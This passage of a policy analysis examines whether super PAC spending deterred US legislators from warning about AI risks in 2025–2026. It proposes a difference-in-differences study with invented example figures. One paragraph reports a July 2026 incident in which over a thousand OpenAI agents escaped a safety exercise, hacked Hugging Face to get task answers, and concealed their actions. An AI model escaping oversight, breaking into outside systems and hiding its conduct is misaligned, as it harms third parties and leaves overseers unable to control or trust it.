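None of these proposals has become law, and a legislator risks much less by sponsoring a bill that will probably stall than by casting a deciding vote. The bills are good evidence of which dangers their sponsors will name, but weaker evidence of what those sponsors would do under pressure.

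### Warnings about jobs

Legislators often discussed labor displacement before the super PACs arrived, and they continued to afterward. At the June 2025 hearing, Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked which workers AI would leave behind and recalled what automation had done to her part of the state. Ro Khanna of California worried about unemployment among young graduates and suggested a federal jobs program and changes to the tax code. Tokuda raised an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a small tax on language model revenue to help pay for economic disruption. Clark responded to most of these concerns by recommending that companies share more data about how people use AI at work.

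In November 2025 Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. At the April roundtable Min predicted "a revolution on our hands" if Congress ignored the effects people in every district would soon feel. The August letter warned that AI could displace millions of workers.

The warnings changed mainly in scale. Brown had talked about apprenticeships and community colleges, and a year later Casar and colleagues cited executives' predictions of unemployment at levels unseen since the Great Depression. In both years legislators took their numbers from the heads of AI companies, which made the warnings harder for the industry to dismiss.

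This continuity doesn't rule out deterrence, but deterrence would probably not show up in what legislators say about jobs. Both spending networks talk about protecting American workers, and a legislator can express concern about jobs without proposing a duty that would cost an AI company much. Members spoke of unemployment as a catastrophe, but none of the main provisions in the five bills above, their strongest regulatory proposals, concerns employment.

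### Why members had more to say in 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos probably explains much of the mood at the April roundtable. The company had limited the model to selected customers because of its hacking skills, and many members brought up the model. But a demonstration of hacking mainly supports a warning about catastrophic misuse. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports that, in its author's meetings with government officials, Mythos got them interested in cybersecurity and then "people stopped there". Some asked him whether it was all hype. His meetings were mostly in Europe and with international bodies, so American legislators may have reacted differently.

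The break-in of July 2026 fits the warnings about loss of control much better. More than a thousand OpenAI agents got out of a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their task, and tried to hide what they were doing. The 19 House members wrote their letter within weeks and described the attack in detail. Sanders cited it when he announced his ban. Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about it and referred to "AI models going rogue". The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act draft would cover almost exactly this kind of accident.

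The break-in also gave legislators who talked about the danger some of the protection against looking alarmist that senators had on cigarettes in 1998. In June 2025 Krishnamoorthi had to illustrate loss of control with a science fiction film. By August 2026 a member could point to the break-in and to the companies' own announcements.

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes talks on a bipartisan safety bill among Senators Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, John Thune of South Dakota and Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate's attempt to stop states from regulating AI. People familiar with the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction.

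OpenAI was lobbying for regulation too, and on September 9 it emailed congressional offices asking them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". When Leading the Future chose to target Bores in November 2025, the White House and the top AI companies mostly agreed that the industry should face few rules. Politico reported that this agreement had broken down by the following summer. A member who called for federal safety rules in September 2026 was asking for something OpenAI said it wanted. Because OpenAI's president was one of the super PAC's largest donors, it would have been awkward for the network to attack her for that.

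Voters may also have mattered. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who wants a select committee on AI, said people at home consistently raised AI as one of their top issues, but he didn't say which dangers they had in mind.

Most of these causes affected every member at once, so they can explain why warnings increased but not why one member spoke and another kept quiet. They also all date from April 2026 or later. The months between August 2025 and the Mythos announcement would be the best period for isolating the threat's effect, because the money was new and no major incident had yet given members a reason to speak, but there is little evidence from those months. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill shows that the threat didn't deter them, but they were among the members least exposed to it.

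### Who says that fear kept members quiet

The most specific claim about legislators' silence is that advisers have been telling members of Congress not to take positions in favor of AI safety. *The Influence Machine* repeated this claim as evidence that Leading the Future's strategy was working, and credited *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, which Eric Neyman posted in April 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. Neyman wrote that he had heard this from "some of my AI policy friends in D.C."

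The claim can't be traced past unnamed friends. Neyman, who supported Bores, gave it as one reason a Bores victory would do more good than he had first thought. His account is hearsay, and the newsletter's version is another step removed from the source. Bores and Leicht made similar claims, also without names, and all three men may have heard the same rumor.

Fear of super PAC spending could still plausibly keep legislators quiet about AI dangers. Campaign consultants routinely tell candidates to avoid subjects that attract hostile money, and Sherrod Brown's loss in 2024 probably gave them another reason to do so. But no member of Congress appears to have said publicly that they kept quiet about an AI danger for this reason. There is not yet even a secondhand account for AI like the one Sean Casten gave of Democrats who feared the crypto industry.

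The closest first-hand testimony comes from outside Congress, in Monique Priestley's description of nervous state legislators during the Bores race.

Some advocates admit to censoring themselves for reasons unrelated to attack ads. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports that its author's think tank removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable, which he now regrets. He says that nearly all the think tanks whose staff discuss extinction freely with him obscure the subject in public. About ten organizations named no specific risks in a joint submission to an international consultation because they worried that officials who disagreed with one example would dismiss the whole document. He declined to sign it.

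A member who hears about AI mostly from advocates will not learn about loss of control if the advocates leave it out. The same essay reports that about 7% of the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or human disempowerment. Leading the Future has no power over most of the groups that wrote to the United Nations, so they must have had other reasons for leaving the subject out. Many probably didn't believe in the danger or wanted to discuss something else, and members of Congress can have the same reasons.

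### A test that could separate fear from everything else

Researchers could get a better answer by following the same members from before August 2025 until after the 2026 elections. For each member they would collect hearing remarks, floor speeches, press releases, letters and bills, with dates, and calculate the share of the member's AI statements that name each harm. They would then compare members who had reason to fear an attack with members who did not:

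Effect of the threat = (change among exposed members) − (change among insulated members)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the July break-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the results for loss of control looked like this:

| Group | Share before August 2025 | Share afterward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to a serious primary | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
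| Retiring or not on the ballot | 10% | 35% | +25 points |

Both groups talk about loss of control more than they used to, but the increase is 10 points smaller among the exposed members, as deterrence predicts. A simple count of warnings would show the increase but miss the difference between the groups.

A member who speaks boldly may attract a challenger because of it, so researchers should measure exposure with facts settled before the threat, such as the result of the member's 2024 primary. Some members may also retire to escape an expensive race, so those who had announced their departure before August 2025 would be a better comparison group than all retiring members. The Senate offers the best comparison, because about two-thirds of senators were not up for election in 2026 and none of them chose that schedule. Even these senators are not completely safe, because Leading the Future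 has promised to stay for several election cycles.

A member who never believed in loss of control can't show whether fear of electoral spending suppresses warnings about it, so the test should focus on members who had already named the danger, such as Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Dunn and Moran at the June 2025 hearing. Anyone who joined the debate later belongs in a separate group, since the break-in may have been what first persuaded them.

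Researchers could also run the comparison on a harm that neither network objects to legislators discussing, such as harm to children. If exposed members also trailed by 10 points there, the more likely cause would be that members in difficult primaries spend their time talking about other things. The gap would suggest fear only if it were larger for the dangers that lead to strict rules on AI companies.

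Primary dates offer another way to check whether members were holding back. Texas and North Carolina held their primaries in March 2026, New York in June, and Massachusetts in September. If members were holding back, they should speak more freely after their own primary, so mentions of AI risks would rise at different times in different states. A national event like the break-in would raise mentions by all members in the same week.

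Researchers could use the same method to study spending by the safety side. They could test whether members whom Public First supported became less willing to criticize Anthropic, and whether Trahan's fellow Democrats grew more cautious about federal safety bills after the ads against her in June. Foushee's signature on the August letter is one piece of evidence against the first possibility.

The main obstacle is that few members had said anything worth measuring. Suppose that 20 members had warned about loss of control before August 2025, half of them exposed and half insulated. If eight of the insulated members kept warning but only five of the exposed ones did, the gap would look large, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about a third of the time. Including state legislators would help, since there are more than 7,000 of them and many write AI bills, though their hearings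 are harder to search. Language models could sort the statements cheaply, as the survey of Congress showed, but people would need to check a sample by hand and confirm the date of every quote.
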